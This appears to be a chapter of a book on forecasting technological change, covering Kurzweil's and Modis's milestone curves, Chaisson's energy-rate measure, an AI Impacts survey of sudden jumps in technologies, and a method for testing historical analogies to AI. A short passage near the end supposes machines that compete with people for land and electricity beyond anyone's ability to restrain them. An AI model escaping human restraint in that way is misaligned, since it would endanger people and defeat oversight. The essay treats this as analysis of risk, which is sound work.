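Some writers avoid choosing between past transformations by putting them all on one curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, including printing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks towards the present. Kurzweil took this as evidence that evolution and technology form a single accelerating process.

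Critics said that Kurzweil had picked milestones that fitted his pattern, so he also plotted 15 lists drawn up by other people, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and got the same result. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected most of these lists for a 2002 paper, drew the opposite conclusion from them. He thought an S-curve fitted better than an exponential, which would mean that change is now about as fast as it will ever be. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he criticised Kurzweil for mistaking the early part of an S-curve for endless acceleration. Modis later added that, if the exponential were right, the previous 20 years should have produced about five milestones as important as the transistor or the internet, and he could find none.

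Modis's check is fairer to Kurzweil's idea than most objections, because it could have supported the idea. But people often need decades to see which inventions were important. Modis's own curve also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, and 13 lists of milestones are weak evidence for such a large claim.

A more basic problem with the lists is that people remember more of the recent past. Suppose somebody picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900, 90 and 9 years, so the points form a nearly perfect line whatever the events were. Using lists by 15 authors doesn't help if they all live in the same period and share this bias. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who notes that printing arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that.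 If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540.

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), the astrophysicist Chaisson measures how much energy flows through each gram of a system per second, rather than ranking events by importance. Converted to watts per kilogram, the rate is about 0.0002 for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain and 50 for modern society. Kinds of systems that appeared more recently tend to have higher rates, and the rise has been faster in culture than in biology. Many individual systems level off along S-curves, as Modis would expect, while the overall curve keeps rising.

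Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity is near but will be "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones, such as the origin of life or of language. He uses "singularity" for any major milestone in evolution, not just the superhuman minds Vinge describes.

Chaisson's measure can't show whether such minds would matter more than earlier milestones. It ranks a laptop, at about 28 watts per kilogram, above a human brain, and gives a fighter jet more than 500 times the brain's score. Chaisson says it measures complexity, not intelligence. But a machine that did the same thinking with half the power would score lower, and the figure fell from 32 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s to 20 for a desktop computer of 1990. An event that is ordinary on the scale of the universe could also end the species that experiences it, and Chaisson grants that his data can't show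 whether machines will merge with people or overwhelm them.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, the group that studied book output, asked a narrower question about how often technologies leap far ahead of their past trends. By 2020 its researchers had examined 37 trends, including the height of buildings, the size of ships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. They drew largely on examples that people had suggested as likely jumps, so their sample should contain more jumps than a random one.

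They measured a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress, and counted a jump of more than 100 years as large. The result depends on which curve they fitted to the past. Suppose the longest bridge in the world spans 500 metres, the record has been growing by 5 metres a year, and someone builds a span of 1,000 metres. The new bridge represents 100 years of progress on a straight-line trend. If the record has instead been growing by 1 per cent a year, it represents about 70 years.

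Ten events produced jumps that were large and well supported by the data, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two Atlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. Printing is not one of them, presumably because the early figures for books are too sparse. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, but on average a trend had only one per thousand years.

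A sudden jump in AI is therefore unlikely in any given year if AI is like these technologies. The survey is less informative about what would follow a jump. The *Great Eastern* was much larger than earlier ships because its builders chose to make it that large, and it lost money as a passenger ship. Its main success was laying the telegraph cable of 1866, which was another of the ten jumps.

Nuclear weapons are more relevant to the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he struggled to think of a historical case in which extending a trend had clashed with reasoning about a new cause. The atomic bomb is a fair candidate. Nothing in the history of explosives suggested a weapon thousands of times more powerful for its weight. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out from nuclear physics that a bomb containing 5 kilograms of uranium-235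 could release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They were right that such a bomb was possible, but they thought a chain reaction needed only about 600 grams of uranium-235, when a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms.

Frisch and Peierls reached the kind of rough but correct conclusion that Yudkowsky hoped for, but they had a large advantage because physicists had already split uranium in the laboratory and measured the energy it released. Nobody had measured anything comparable for self-improving AI in 2008, and the measurements from 2026 are still too imprecise to settle whether it would run away.

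### A test for an analogy

A reader of *Failure By Analogy*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, suggested using analogies to generate guesses. Birds fly by flapping their wings, so it is sensible to try flapping in a flying machine, provided that the inventor then checks whether it works. People who tried it failed. In 1799 George Cayley separated the two jobs of a bird's wings, which are to hold the bird up and to push it forward. A fixed wing can do the first and an engine the second, so aircraft have wings but don't flap them.

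The same approach can test a historical comparison, in three steps:

1. Name a cause that the past event and the new one share.
2. Derive the prediction from that cause alone.
3. Look for differences that would stop the cause from having the same effect.

Someone comparing AI to printing could argue that the two will have similar effects because both make it cheap to copy what people have written. One prediction is that unreliable material will spread before anyone has good ways to check it. This holds up fairly well, because it requires only that copying is cheap and checking is slow. The prediction that AI will take centuries to change society, as printing did, fails because the things that slowed printing, such as heavy books, don't slow AI. People remained the inventors after printing because a press can't think, not because copying was cheap, so the prediction that they will remain the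 inventors with AI also fails.

The rise of humans and an intelligence explosion would share the cause Vinge gave in 1993, a faster way of inventing. On this basis, we can expect invention to speed up if AI takes over all of research and thinks faster than people. We can't predict by how much, because experiments would still take time and AI may not get the one-off gain that humans got from culture.

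The shared cause, a faster inventor, doesn't support Vinge's claim about foreknowledge, because the people who watch it still have language. That claim needs a different shared cause, a second break as large as the arrival of language.

The moa's extinction also depended on more than speed. Speed made the hunters dangerous, but the moa died out because people wanted to eat them and the birds could not escape. People would be in a similar position if machines wanted the same land and electricity and nobody could restrain them. Thinking fast makes machines harder to restrain, but it doesn't determine what they want.

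Hanson would probably object that this test lets the inside view back in, since somebody has to say what the causes are, and historians still argue about what caused the Industrial Revolution. *Vet Abstractions* repeats his complaint that people who discuss AI risk trust their own concepts too readily, and advises them to collect examples and see which claims fit. The second step allows for that kind of check. A cause that predicts faster invention after humans appeared should also predict how fast people invented things when they had the same brains but different ways of sharing knowledge. The long gap between the first modern brains and the first farms suggests that brains alone are the wrong cause.
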